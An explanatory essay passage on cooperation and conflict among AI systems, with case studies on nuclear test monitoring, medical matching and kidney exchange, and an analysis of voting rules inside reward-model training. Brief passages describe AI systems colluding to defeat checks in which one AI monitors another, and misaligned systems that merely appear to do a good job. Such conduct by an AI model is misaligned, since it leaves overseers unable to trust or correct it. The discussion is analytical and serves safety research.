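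Carl Shulman, another commenter, expected governments to step in. By his figures, the United States, its main allies and China accounted for about two-fifths of the world economy and a larger share of its AI industry. He argued that if their AI advisers were honest, they would warn leaders that everyone, including the leaders themselves, was about to die, and that so few powers could make a deal. Shulman accepted that these powers might still knowingly take huge risks. Critch put the chance that two or more cultures would race each other to human extinction this century at 10% or more, and the chance of a single power taking over the world at about 3%.

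Kosoy and Christiano seem to have the stronger argument about this particular story, because agents whose owners all end up dead can hardly have served them well. But the towns' agents were loyal and still overdrew the reservoir. Loyal agents would certainly look for a deal. Whether they could find one and make it binding depends partly on tools for bargaining and commitment that somebody has to build.

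The two sides were also closer on practical matters than they sounded. Critch wanted the next able newcomer to study how companies and countries with powerful AI could bargain, since trillion-dollar companies were already trying to make their systems obey, but he did not want Christiano to give up alignment research. Christiano doubted that commercial incentives would be enough to align AI systems, because many customers would be reasonably happy with a misaligned system that appeared to do a good job.

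### Three needs that a sceptic granted

Kosoy did accept that a world with many AI systems might require more technical research, for three reasons:

1. AI systems that are loyal to different users may still overuse a shared resource, as the towns' agents did. Designers may be able to prevent this by building the systems in particular ways.
2. An aligned system may have to compete with unaligned ones that are already in use, so safety must not make it less capable. Kosoy suspected that nobody could fully achieve this and that aligned systems would need a large head start.
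3. One system may have to serve several users. Someone then has to balance the users' goals and solve the mechanism design problem that comes with it, such as how to stop people from gaining by misreporting what they want.

Kosoy added that if researchers solved single-principal alignment, loyal AI systems might design ways to cooperate themselves, because each would have a reason to become cooperative if there was even a small chance that its rivals would too.

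The third need is only partly technical, because someone with the authority still has to decide how much each user's goals count.

### Research and its users

In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, Critch (2024) warned researchers that they could not escape politics by choosing the right technical field, because the safety of any technical advance in AI depends on who uses it. An AI system that obeys its user can help that user build a dangerous one. Tools that show developers how a model works inside also help them build the next model faster. A system that only makes true statements can still answer questions about how to make an unsafe one. Critch wanted researchers to form an explicit picture of who will apply their ideas and how.

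One reader objected that this depends on which danger is greatest. Someone who mainly fears AI systems that nobody can control may reasonably work on making them obedient without studying who will use them, because more obedience helps on balance even if some people misuse it. The objection is fair, but such a researcher is still relying on a judgement about society.

Critch's argument also applies to the fields he favours. A good bargaining algorithm could help two countries avoid a war, but it could also help two companies fix prices.

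### A field for cooperation

A month after Critch's 2020 post, Dafoe and colleagues proposed that AI researchers treat cooperation as its own field, called Cooperative AI. They defined it as AI research aimed at helping people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. The work would include building agents that can cooperate and tools that help people cooperate. Much of the relevant research already existed in areas such as game theory and language processing, and they thought researchers in these areas would probably make more progress by talking to each other.

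They add a fourth capability to communication, commitment and institutions: understanding what others want, believe and can do. Traffic gives an example of each. A self-driving car has to understand that a pedestrian looking at a phone may not have noticed it. It should also be able to warn the cars behind about debris on the road. When it wants to cross several busy lanes, another driver may make room only if the car can commit to keep moving and not stay in that driver's lane. An institution, such as a congestion charge, can improve traffic as a whole. AI may help to calculate the best charge, but a city council still has to impose it.

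Countries preparing for a pandemic face similar problems on a much larger scale. They have to agree on how to divide the cost fairly, report outbreaks honestly and share supplies when the pressure to hoard them is greatest. Dafoe and colleagues use this example to show how valuable better cooperation might be, but they do not expect the new field to start there.

They share Critch's worry about misuse. People can use their skill at cooperating to exclude others, and some of the abilities that help parties cooperate also help them coerce. For example, an agent that can make a believable promise may be able to make a believable threat.

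Other researchers doubt that agents aligned separately will stay aligned when they are put together. In *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025) imagine AI agents for a charity, two governments and a logistics firm that have to deliver medical aid after an earthquake. All four parties want the aid to arrive, but the charity wants it to go where the need is greatest, each government wants its own citizens to come first, and the firm wants to keep costs down. As the agents negotiate, they learn from each other and adapt, and they may end up following the values of the dominant party. Carichon and colleagues therefore want researchers to test alignment in groups, using simulations and shared benchmarks. Theirs is a position paper and does not report results from any such tests.

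### Three kinds of failure and seven jobs for governance

Hammond and colleagues classify failures by what the agents want and whether they should cooperate. Miscoordination and conflict are failures to cooperate. The third kind, collusion, is cooperation between AI systems that should be competing, usually in secret and at someone else's expense. For instance, after German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, profit margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors.

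Collusion between AI systems also threatens safety research. Many proposals for controlling advanced AI use one system to check another, and the check is worthless if the two are working together. Research that only made agents better at cooperating could therefore weaken these checks.

The same paper does not expect technical research to be enough. Companies tend to do too little about problems that they share with their competitors, so Hammond and colleagues suggest seven jobs for governance:

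- Fund research on how AI systems interact, and organise prizes and competitions.
- Promote tests of several agents together, and help rival developers to take part despite their worries about commercial secrets.
- Encourage or require documents that show which AI systems depend on the same data or tools, and so might fail together.
- Support shared infrastructure, such as identity records for agents, incident reports and ways to undo an agent's actions.
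- Restrict some uses, for example with emergency halts like those that stop trading when share prices move too sharply.
- Work out who is liable when several agents cause harm together.
- Make society more resilient, so that important systems fail gradually and not all at once.

Several of these jobs depend on technical work. Researchers are still working out, for example, what tests of interacting agents should look for.

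Technical work depends on governance in turn. Researchers have found ways for learning agents to reward each other for cooperating, but as of early 2025 they had made them work only in fairly simple simulations and had not really transferred them to language-model agents. Some also require every agent to use the same learning algorithm, or require someone to change the agents' goals. Hammond and colleagues think such methods are unlikely to help when self-interested companies build their agents independently.

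## Has technical research helped settle political conflicts before?

Shah argued for leaving these conflicts to governance, partly on the grounds that people had settled similar ones without much technical research. Researchers did try to help with nuclear arms control, the hiring of junior doctors and the exchange of kidneys for transplant. In each case, their research changed the outcome or could have, but politics determined how much effect it had.

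### The 1963 test ban

By the mid-1950s, radioactive fallout from nuclear tests had alarmed people around the world, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began to discuss a ban. Each superpower wanted the other to stop, but neither wanted to stop while its rival carried on in secret, so they were in much the same position as the two towns. A promise not to test meant little unless others could detect a breach. Tests in the air or the sea were fairly easy to detect because they spread debris and sound waves. But a deep underground explosion may give off nothing detectable except seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce.

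Experts from both sides met in Geneva in the summer of 1958. According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), the experts had data from only one underground nuclear test, of 1.7 kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT). They recommended a network of about 170 monitoring posts, which they expected to identify 90% of underground events of five kilotons or more. Inspectors might have to visit the sites of the remaining 10%, which the Soviet side expected to number about 20 a year and the American side about 100.

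Within months, American negotiators returned with new data suggesting that explosions were much harder to tell from earthquakes than previously thought. A US Air Force seismologist told Congress that in the Soviet Union and China alone, 100 to 500 earthquakes a year would look just like five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s it was clear that the true figure was about zero. Albert Latter of the Rand Corporation calculated that a country could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300 if it set off the bomb in a large cavity, a method called decoupling. The Soviet delegates asked why a country that wanted a treaty would spend money on ways to cheat.

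The argument then narrowed to how many inspections a year to allow on Soviet territory. The United States asked for 20 and later for 8 to 10, while the Soviet Union offered 2 or 3. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that President Kennedy would have considered 6 or even 5. Seismologists could estimate how many suspicious events to expect, but not how much spying the Soviet Union should tolerate. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep testing in every environment, and their opposition would have doomed a treaty in the Senate.

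Richards and Zavales think governments kept asking technical experts to answer political questions. An expert can estimate the chance that a network misses an explosion, but whether that chance is acceptable is a political question.

The treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It did not provide for inspectors, because each side expected its own instruments to detect violations. Underground tests, which were the hardest to detect, stayed legal. Fallout dropped sharply, but over the next three decades six countries conducted more than 1,500 underground tests, or about one a week.

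### Better instruments

The talks transformed seismology. Before 1960, US seismology received about $0.7 million a year in national support. An official panel recommended roughly $18 million, and the government provided it. Some of it funded a worldwide network of about 125 standard recording stations.

During the talks, experts had relied almost entirely on the first seismic wave to reach a station. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, so the ground should first move up at every station, whereas an earthquake should make it move down at some. But background noise often hid the first movement. A better method compares body waves, which travel through the Earth's interior, with surface waves. If an earthquake and an explosion produce body waves of the same size, the earthquake usually produces much larger surface waves. In Nevada, the difference was 0.8 units on the magnitude scale,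 where each unit is a factor of ten, so the earthquakes' surface waves were about six times larger. Seismologists were working out this method in the early 1960s, too late to influence the treaty.

Poor data could also have made a treaty unequal. In 1960, the two sides nearly agreed on a treaty allowing underground tests below magnitude 4.75. American experts thought this meant about 19 kilotons, using the formula m = 3.9 + ⅔ log Y, where m is the magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. Later measurements gave m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y for the Nevada test site and m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y for the main Soviet site. The limit would therefore have allowed the Americans about 10 kilotons at their site and the Soviets only about 2.5 at theirs.

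Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s, monitoring had reached the standard the United States had wanted in 1963, but negotiators did not produce a full test ban until 1996. The gap of nearly 30 years suggests that inadequate monitoring was not the main obstacle for most of that time. Better detection does seem to have been necessary, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits it with helping negotiators reach the ban, along with an earlier treaty that limited the size of underground tests.

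### A working network and an unfinished treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. Its negotiators in Geneva failed to reach the unanimity they needed, so the United Nations General Assembly adopted the treaty by a vote, as IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts. It takes effect only when all 44 listed countries have ratified it. By 24 September 2026, 188 countries had signed and 179 had ratified, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, but the treaty still lacked ratifications from nine of the 44. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

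When the US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, opponents argued that other countries would cheat without getting caught and that a ban on testing would make it harder to modernise American weapons. Better instruments can help address the objection about cheating, but not the one about modernising weapons.

The monitoring network, meanwhile, is nearly complete. The *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the CTBTO, which runs the network, lists 293 certified stations out of a planned 321. They pick up waves in the ground, the oceans and the air, and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The network can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, a tenth of the size the 1958 experts were aiming for, and it detected all six of North Korea's declared tests (Floyd, 2026, *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*).

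In February 2026, the United States accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020, which China denied. Floyd (2026) said in a second statement that the network had recorded two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart, but that they were too weak to identify their cause with confidence. Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* that Norwegian seismologists could not confirm or refute the accusation either.

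American officials said that China had used decoupling. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, which found that the best result on record, in salt, reduced the apparent yield by a factor of 70. In rock like that at China's test site, the factor would be between 20 and 40, so an explosion of 400 tonnes would look like one of 10 to 20 tonnes. Latter's figure of 300 was too high, but the basic idea was right. Trevithick (2026) reports in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the United States recently blew up a tunnel with conventional explosives to learn how to recognise a decoupled test.

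The treaty allows on-site inspections to investigate such a case, but only once it is in force. Both the accuser and the accused are among the nine countries keeping it from taking effect.

So despite good detection tools, no country is yet legally bound by the full ban on nuclear tests. The tools may still have discouraged testing, as North Korea is the only country known to have exploded a nuclear device this century. But it is hard to tell how much of this restraint comes from fear of detection, because countries that have already tested hundreds of weapons may have little need to test more.

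### Proving that a warhead is real

Nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia have limited deployed long-range weapons, which sit in missile silos, submarines and bombers where inspectors can count them. A treaty that also covered warheads in storage would be harder to check. An inspector would need to know that the object in a container was a real warhead rather than a dummy, but its owner would not allow a close look because the warhead's design is secret.

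Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, proposed a solution in 2012, and the journal Nature published a fuller version, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). They adapted the zero-knowledge proof, which Town A could also use to vouch for its pump software. The later version goes roughly as follows:

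1. Both sides accept one warhead as a genuine reference.
2. The owner secretly loads two sets of neutron detectors. Each detector starts with exactly the count that would bring it to a fixed total, say 5,000, after neutrons had passed through a genuine warhead.
3. The inspector chooses at random which set to use on the reference and which on the item being tested.
4. The owner fires neutrons through both objects. If both are genuine, every detector ends up at about 5,000.

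Suppose a genuine warhead lets 1,800 neutrons through to one detector. The owner loads that detector with 3,200 beforehand, so the total is 5,000, which doesn't reveal the 1,800. If someone has removed some plutonium and 2,300 neutrons get through, the total is 5,500. Random variation in a count of 5,000 is about 71 (its square root), so an excess of 500 is easy to detect. In computer simulations, the 2012 version of the method could detect the removal of 800 grams of plutonium.

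The owner might try to cheat by loading one set of detectors to suit a fake. But the owner does not know which set the inspector will use on the fake, so the mismatch has a 50% chance of showing. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

The method shows only that the objects match. *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a review by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, points out that every item could be an empty container and still pass. The inspector needs some other reason to trust the reference warhead, such as having seen it come off a deployed missile, and someone has to guard it between inspections. A failed test also reveals some of the secret information. That might deter cheating, but an honest owner whose warhead was slightly out of position would reveal some too.

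No treaty uses the method. Glaser told Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Nuclear Science* that negotiators had not yet taken up the problem of verifying the warheads themselves. In an interview with Davinroy in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Goldston described the researchers' position as "Wait and Hurry Up", meaning that there is enough money to explore the idea, and one day politicians will suddenly ask what they have. This is a fair argument for doing such research early, since seismologists had to do theirs during the negotiations and found the best method too late.

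### Matching doctors to hospitals

In the 1940s, American hospitals competed for new doctors by making offers earlier and earlier, until some students had jobs two years before they graduated. Medical schools tried to stop this by withholding information about students until an agreed date. Hospitals then made offers with very short deadlines, and in 1949 they rejected even a 12-hour waiting period as too long. This was a social dilemma because each hospital gained by moving first, but all of them ended up choosing among students they knew too little about.

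In the early 1950s, the hospitals and medical schools set up a central clearing house. It used an algorithm now known as deferred acceptance, which the economists David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described in 1962, independently of the clearing house. Students and hospitals rank each other. In the version where students apply, each student starts with their first choice. Each hospital provisionally keeps the applicants it likes best, up to the number of places it has, and rejects the rest. Rejected students apply to their next choice, and a hospital can drop someone it was keeping if it prefers a new applicant. The process stops when no rejected student has anywhere left to apply.

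The result is stable, meaning that no student and hospital would both prefer each other to the matches they got. They therefore have no reason to make a private deal, so the clearing house needs little policing.

Britain provides some evidence that the algorithm matters. Its regions had similar problems in the 1960s and tried various clearing houses. Alvin Roth, who later shared a Nobel prize for work on matching, compared eight of these schemes. The two that produced stable results survived, but four of the other six collapsed. The two unstable schemes that survived were small ones at Cambridge and the London Hospital, where social pressure may have been enough to make people comply. The sample is small, and the regions may have differed in other ways, but laboratory experiments with two of the algorithms supported the same conclusion.

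Stability leaves some questions of fairness open. Suppose two students, Ana and Ben, prefer the City and Harbour hospitals respectively, but City prefers Ben and Harbour prefers Ana. Both students get their first choice if students apply, and both hospitals get theirs if hospitals make the offers. Both results are stable, so somebody has to decide which side to favour. The American clearing house originally favoured hospitals, and in the 1990s students objected. Roth and Elliott Peranson redesigned the algorithm so that students applied, and the clearing house adopted it. The two researchers found that the change would affect only about one student in a thousand. This showed the hospitals how little they would lose by giving way, though it did not prove that the students were right.

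In *The Economist as Engineer* (2002), Roth compared this work to designing a suspension bridge. The basic physics is simple, but an engineer also has to deal with metal fatigue, soil, wind and waves. For the doctors, one complication was couples who wanted jobs in the same city. Roth had proved that a stable result may not exist when the market includes couples, but when he and Peranson ran their algorithm on data from past years, it found a stable result every time. Roth concluded that economists who design markets need experiments and computer simulations as well as theorems.

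Technical solutions may also need support from legislators. In 2002, several doctors sued, arguing that the matching system broke competition law and held down their pay. Congress passed a law protecting the system in 2004. The algorithm could not have resolved the doctors' complaint because it treats salaries as fixed.

### Exchanging kidneys

Many people who need a kidney have a relative who is willing to give one but is not a match. If each donor in two such pairs matches the other pair's patient, the donors can swap. Surgeons were arranging a few swaps before economists became involved. In 2004, Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver showed how to organise them on a large scale.

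A computer treats each pair as a point and draws an arrow from one pair to another if the first pair's donor could give to the second pair's patient. It then looks for closed loops, in which every patient whose donor gives a kidney also receives one, and picks the combination of loops that produces the most transplants. In simulations with 100 pairs, the economists found that two-way swaps alone led to about 50 transplants. Allowing three-way swaps as well raised this to about 60, and allowing longer loops added almost no more.

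That was useful to know because long loops are hard to arrange. No court will force someone to give up a kidney, so a donor could back out once their own relative had received one. Hospitals therefore operated on everyone in a loop at the same time, so that donors didn't have to rely on each other's promises. This requires four operating theatres for a two-way swap and six for a three-way one.

Exchanges now account for more than 1,000 transplants a year in the United States, where about 90,000 people are waiting for a kidney.

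The US Congress set the most important rule in 1984, when it banned buying and selling organs for transplant, so the economists had to look for the best system without prices. Iran, by contrast, allows regulated payments to kidney donors. Lawyers also wondered whether a swap was a kind of payment, since each donor gives a kidney in return for another one. Congress clarified in 2007 that exchanges were legal. Doctors and officials decide how much priority to give to children or to patients who are especially hard to match, and programmers then build those priorities into the software.

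### What the record says about AI

Matching doctors and exchanging kidneys are the best-known successes of market design, and nuclear testing is among the most closely studied problems in arms control, so these cases cannot show how often technical research helps to settle conflicts. To find out, someone would have to count how often it helped across a long list of past conflicts, including the many that ended through elections, court rulings or strikes. Shah could still be right about most conflicts.

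The cases count against the stronger claim that such research hardly matters. Governments had no reliable way to detect underground explosions, so they banned only the tests they could detect. The choice of algorithm seems to have affected which British clearing houses lasted. But the research succeeded only where somebody with authority wanted it to. Hospitals agreed to use a clearing house, and Congress protected it. The test-ban network is impressive engineering, but nine governments can still block inspections.

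Kidney exchange is probably a poor guide to conflicts between AI systems. Everyone who joins can gain, and a patient who is not matched is no worse off than before. Two towns in a drought, by contrast, have to decide who goes without water, and no way of dividing it avoids that choice. The doctors' case is a little closer, because hospitals were competing and had reasons to abandon the shared arrangement, but they belonged to one profession in one country, and rival states with powerful AI have no comparable tie.

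The test ban is a better comparison, although it may make the technical problem look too easy. A large underground explosion shakes the ground in other countries whether or not the government responsible cooperates. Training or running a forbidden AI model sends out no such signal, so checking compliance with an agreement would depend much more on access the other side grants. Seismologists also had about a decade to improve their methods while the weapons they were watching for stayed much the same. AI systems are changing much faster, so a test that works on this year's models may not work on next year's.

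## Can an algorithm decide between people who want different things?

If the two towns merge their AI systems into one, somebody still has to tell it which town gets less water in a drought. A natural way to divide the work is for engineers to build a controller that can serve any set of values, and for voters and politicians to choose the values. Engineers then wouldn't have to settle moral arguments or voters follow the mathematics, but this works only if neither job interferes with the other.

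### Can engineers leave the values blank?

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Iason Gabriel of DeepMind called this idea the "simple thesis" and doubted it. He looked at reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. The method suits moral theories that also involve maximising something, such as utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total happiness. It may suit rights less well. A right to drinking water is supposed to hold even when cutting someone off would benefit everybody else, but a system built to maximise a total is likely to cut that person off. Engineers who choose a training method may therefore unintentionally make some moral views easier to build in than others.

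Gabriel argued that someone still has to choose whose values count, even if a system copies a person of good character or infers people's values from records of what they do. Someone has to pick the person to copy, or decide whether the records should include the behaviour of fanatics.

Grietzer (2024), writing for the AI Objectives Institute, similarly criticised what he called "content indifference", the assumption that engineers can aim a system at any goal equally well. He accepted that somebody may discover a fully general method, but thought it just as plausible that each kind of value will be easy to reach with some training methods and hard with others. He also worried that early AI systems will change the economy and the beliefs of the people who later choose the values.

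The simple thesis looks somewhat more plausible now than it did in 2020, because developers can train a model on a list of principles in ordinary language and later swap that list for another. But a principle such as "respect everyone's needs" is not enough for the controller to decide which town to ration. The controller also needs a rule for weighing people's conflicting wishes, and any such rule is both a piece of mathematics and a moral choice.

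### Sixty households against forty

Suppose Town A has 60 households, Town B has 40, and the controller has three plans for a drought. Plan X rations only Town B. Plan Y rations both towns. Plan Z closes the reservoir and brings in water by lorry. Town A's households all rank the plans X, Y, Z, and Town B's all rank them Y, Z, X.

Majority rule picks X, which beats both Y and Z by 60 votes to 40. The Borda count gives a plan 2 points for each first-place ranking, 1 for each second and 0 for each third.

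| Plan | Points from Town A | Points from Town B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| **Y** | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| **Z** | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The Borda count picks Y. A defender of majority rule can point out that most households rank X first. A defender of the Borda count can answer that 40 households rank X last, while none rank Y last. Both are right about the numbers, and they can't settle what the towns owe each other by doing more arithmetic.

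Neither rule accounts for how strongly people feel. If Y would leave Town A with a few brown lawns and X would close Town B's hospital, Y seems the better plan. If Y would instead shut the factory where most of Town A works, and X would only stop Town B from washing its cars, the case for X is much stronger, even though the rankings could be the same.

### What the theorems rule out

A clever engineer might hope to find a voting rule without such drawbacks. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that there are limits to what anyone can find. With at least three options and a finite number of voters, no rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

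- It accepts any combination of individual rankings and always returns a complete group ranking that does not run in circles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No voter is a dictator, whose preferences the group always follows.

Majority rule fails the first condition. If a third of voters rank the plans XYZ, a third YZX and a third ZXY, then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by two to one. The Borda count fails the third condition. If the lorry firm goes bankrupt and Z drops off the list, X gets 60 points and Y gets 40, so X now wins. Nobody had ranked Z first, yet including it changed the winner. This gives a good deal of power to whoever writes the list of options.

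The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s, applies to rules that pick one winner from people's rankings. If such a rule doesn't use chance, accepts any rankings, and has at least three possible winners, then either one voter always gets their way or somebody can sometimes gain by lying about their preferences.

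Under the Borda count, Town A can gain by lying. If 21 of its households pretend to rank the plans X, Z, Y, then Y's total falls to 119 and X wins with 120. But if all 60 lie, Town B can respond by putting Z first, and Z wins by 140 to 120, although most households like it least.

There are ways around both theorems, but each has a drawback. Drawing one household at random and following its first choice removes any reason to lie, but it gives X a 60% chance and Y a 40% chance, and few towns would want to choose their water supply by lottery. The difficulties also disappear if preferences follow a simple enough pattern. Suppose the only issue is how full to keep the reservoir, and every household has a favourite level and likes other levels less the further they are from it. With an odd number of households, the middle one's favourite beats every other level in a majority vote, and nobody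 gains by lying. This works only if the households' real preferences fit the pattern, which an engineer can check but can't bring about.

### The election inside a chatbot's training

Chatbot developers already combine the wishes of people who disagree, often without treating it as a vote. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people pick the better of two answers to the same request. Developers use these choices to build a reward model, a program that scores answers, and then train the chatbot to give answers that score highly. In the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, each answer has a score r, and the chance that a person picks answer a over answer b is e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)). The model treats all the raters as a single person whose choices are slightly random.

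*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that when raters disagree, this formula ranks answers by their Borda count. An option's Borda count here is the average share of comparisons it wins. Plan X wins 60% of comparisons against each rival, so its average is 60%. Plan Y wins 40% against X and 100% against Z, an average of 70%. Plan Z averages 20%. A reward model that learned from the 100 households would therefore favour Y, even if its developers did not intend to use the Borda count.

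The proof assumes unlimited data, raters who compare every pair equally often, and a reward model that can give any option any score. Real training departs from all three. If the households compared X with Y far more often than they compared either with Z, X would win, so the person who decides which pairs to show can change the winner.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imaginary chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, American government aid for students from poor families. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grants less. This slightly improves the service for most customers but badly hurts the few who need the money. A comparison shows which answer someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved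 that no method using only such pooled comparisons can always rank the answers by average benefit. Raters also have a reason to lie, as Town A's households did.

They propose a reward model that gives each answer a spread of scores, so that developers can see where raters disagree. They tested it on data in which people had judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful replies, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply above the safe one 25% of the time. When they used the bottom of each answer's spread as its score, the best version did so 13% of the time, and its accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. Scoring answers this way is also a kind of voting rule, because it gives something close to a veto to whoever dislikes an answer most. That seems right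 for instructions on making weapons, but it would be much harder to defend for a question about abortion.

### Proofs about unanimity and average satisfaction

The usual method of training a reward model can violate even a seemingly weak condition of Arrow's, that if every rater prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer should score higher. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* for linear reward models, which score an answer by adding up its features with fixed weights. A reward model can't give each answer a separate score of its own, because it has to score answers that no rater has seen.

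Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain how a small preference that everybody shares can lose out. When raters disagree, training keeps the differences between scores small, which limits how far the model can separate answers. The comparisons that are most common, or that involve the biggest differences, have the most influence on which answers it separates.

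They also apply the idea to written principles, treating each principle as a voter. The chatbot's reward model may then score an answer higher than another that is both more helpful and less toxic. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that this can still happen when the reward model uses a more complicated formula (a polynomial of any fixed degree) or a simple neural network of any fixed width.

Researchers have found several partial remedies. Ge and colleagues designed a rule that always respects unanimity and also follows the majority on every pair of answers whenever a linear model can. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that broke these two requirements less often than the standard linear method. Hollender and Kraiczy propose keeping the usual training and changing the data. They proved that, under suitable assumptions, a linear reward model respects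 unanimity if the comparisons are spread evenly in every direction and are all the same size, although it may still overrule a majority.

The proofs show that all these failures are possible, but not how often they occur in commercial chatbots. Large groups of raters seldom agree unanimously, so the problem matters most when a developer combines a handful of principles.

Other proofs concern average satisfaction. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define a training method's distortion as the best average satisfaction anyone could achieve, divided by the average the method achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 is perfect. They proved that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

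(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

where β measures how reliably people choose the option they like better. The bound is 1.08 when β is 1 and about 2.5 when β is 5. It gets worse as people choose more reliably because near-random choices contain information about strength of feeling. Someone who picks tea over coffee 55% of the time probably cares less than someone who picks it 95% of the time. If everyone always picks their favourite, that information is gone.

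An alternative called Nash learning reaches this bound. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a head-to-head vote. The standard method's distortion is roughly twice as large or more when β is high. It is far larger when developers also require the chatbot to stay close to its original behaviour, as they usually do.

In the reservoir case, however, Nash learning would pick X, because X beats both of its rivals. Switching from the standard method to Nash learning would therefore move the rationing from both towns to Town B alone. It could also lower average satisfaction. If a household's satisfaction is 1 with its first choice, ½ with its second and 0 with its third, X gives the 100 households a total of 60 and Y gives them 70. Nash learning has the better worst-case guarantee, but the standard method can still do better in a particular case. The towns also might not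 want to maximise average satisfaction.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee from the whole population to many groups at once, even if the groups overlap. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. This is progress for chatbots, which can give different answers to different users. It would not help with a reservoir, because both towns have to live with the same plan. Somebody also has to list the groups before training begins, and a group not on the list gets no guarantee of its own.

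### When the towns expect different weather

The towns may disagree about what will happen as well as about what they want. The economist John Harsanyi showed that if people have the same beliefs, a system that serves them efficiently must act as if it gave each person's satisfaction a fixed weight and maximised the total. In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), Desai, Critch and Russell worked out what happens when beliefs differ.

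In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Splitting the cake would give each of them 20. They could instead agree that Alice gets it all if it looks red and Bob gets it all if it looks green. Each then expects 90% of 30, or 27, so both prefer the bet.

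The general theorem is that an efficient system must continually settle bets of this kind, by multiplying each party's weight by the probability that party assigned to what the system has since observed. Suppose the towns start with equal weights, and Town A expects a drought in 20% of years while Town B expects one in 60%. After one drought, the weights are in the ratio 0.2 to 0.6, or 25% to 75%. After two droughts in a row, they are 10% to 90%.

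A plan is "efficient" here if it lies on the Pareto frontier when each party judges the plan by its own forecast. That is a questionable standard for public services. Alice and Bob each expected 27, but one of them will get 30 and the other nothing, whereas splitting the cake would have given them a total of 40. A town with better meteorologists would gradually gain control of the reservoir, and would have the most control when water was scarce. The towns could reasonably refuse such a deal, even though both would expect to gain from it.

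The losing town might also withdraw. Desai and colleagues ran a simple version in which an agent crossed a simulated frozen lake towards one of two goals. One owner believed that the ice was slippery and the other believed that it was not. The agent set off towards the first owner's goal, but turned towards the other owner's goal after eight steps without a slip. The first owner's estimate of its future reward then fell sharply. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that a losing party may be tempted to stop cooperating at that point. The theorem also does not set the starting weights, so the towns would have to negotiate them beforehand.

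### A machine that looks for common ground

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that researchers at Google DeepMind built to help people agree. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. About five people privately write down their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each person would rank them. The system treats the predicted rankings as votes to choose a winning statement. The group then criticises that statement, and the system revises it.

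The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. In one, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator, a member of the public who had some training and was promised a bonus. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. In other groups, members' opinions also moved closer together. The researchers scored an 80–20 split as 60 points of agreement, and scores rose by about 8 points on average. Scores did not change in groups whose members only read each other's opinions.

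Minority views made up 29% of opinions on average and had a weight of 29% in the first statements, rising to 36% after members had sent in their criticisms. The researchers then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. They found some evidence that groups shifted in the same direction on five of nine issues. Support for easier entry for asylum seekers, for example, rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change.

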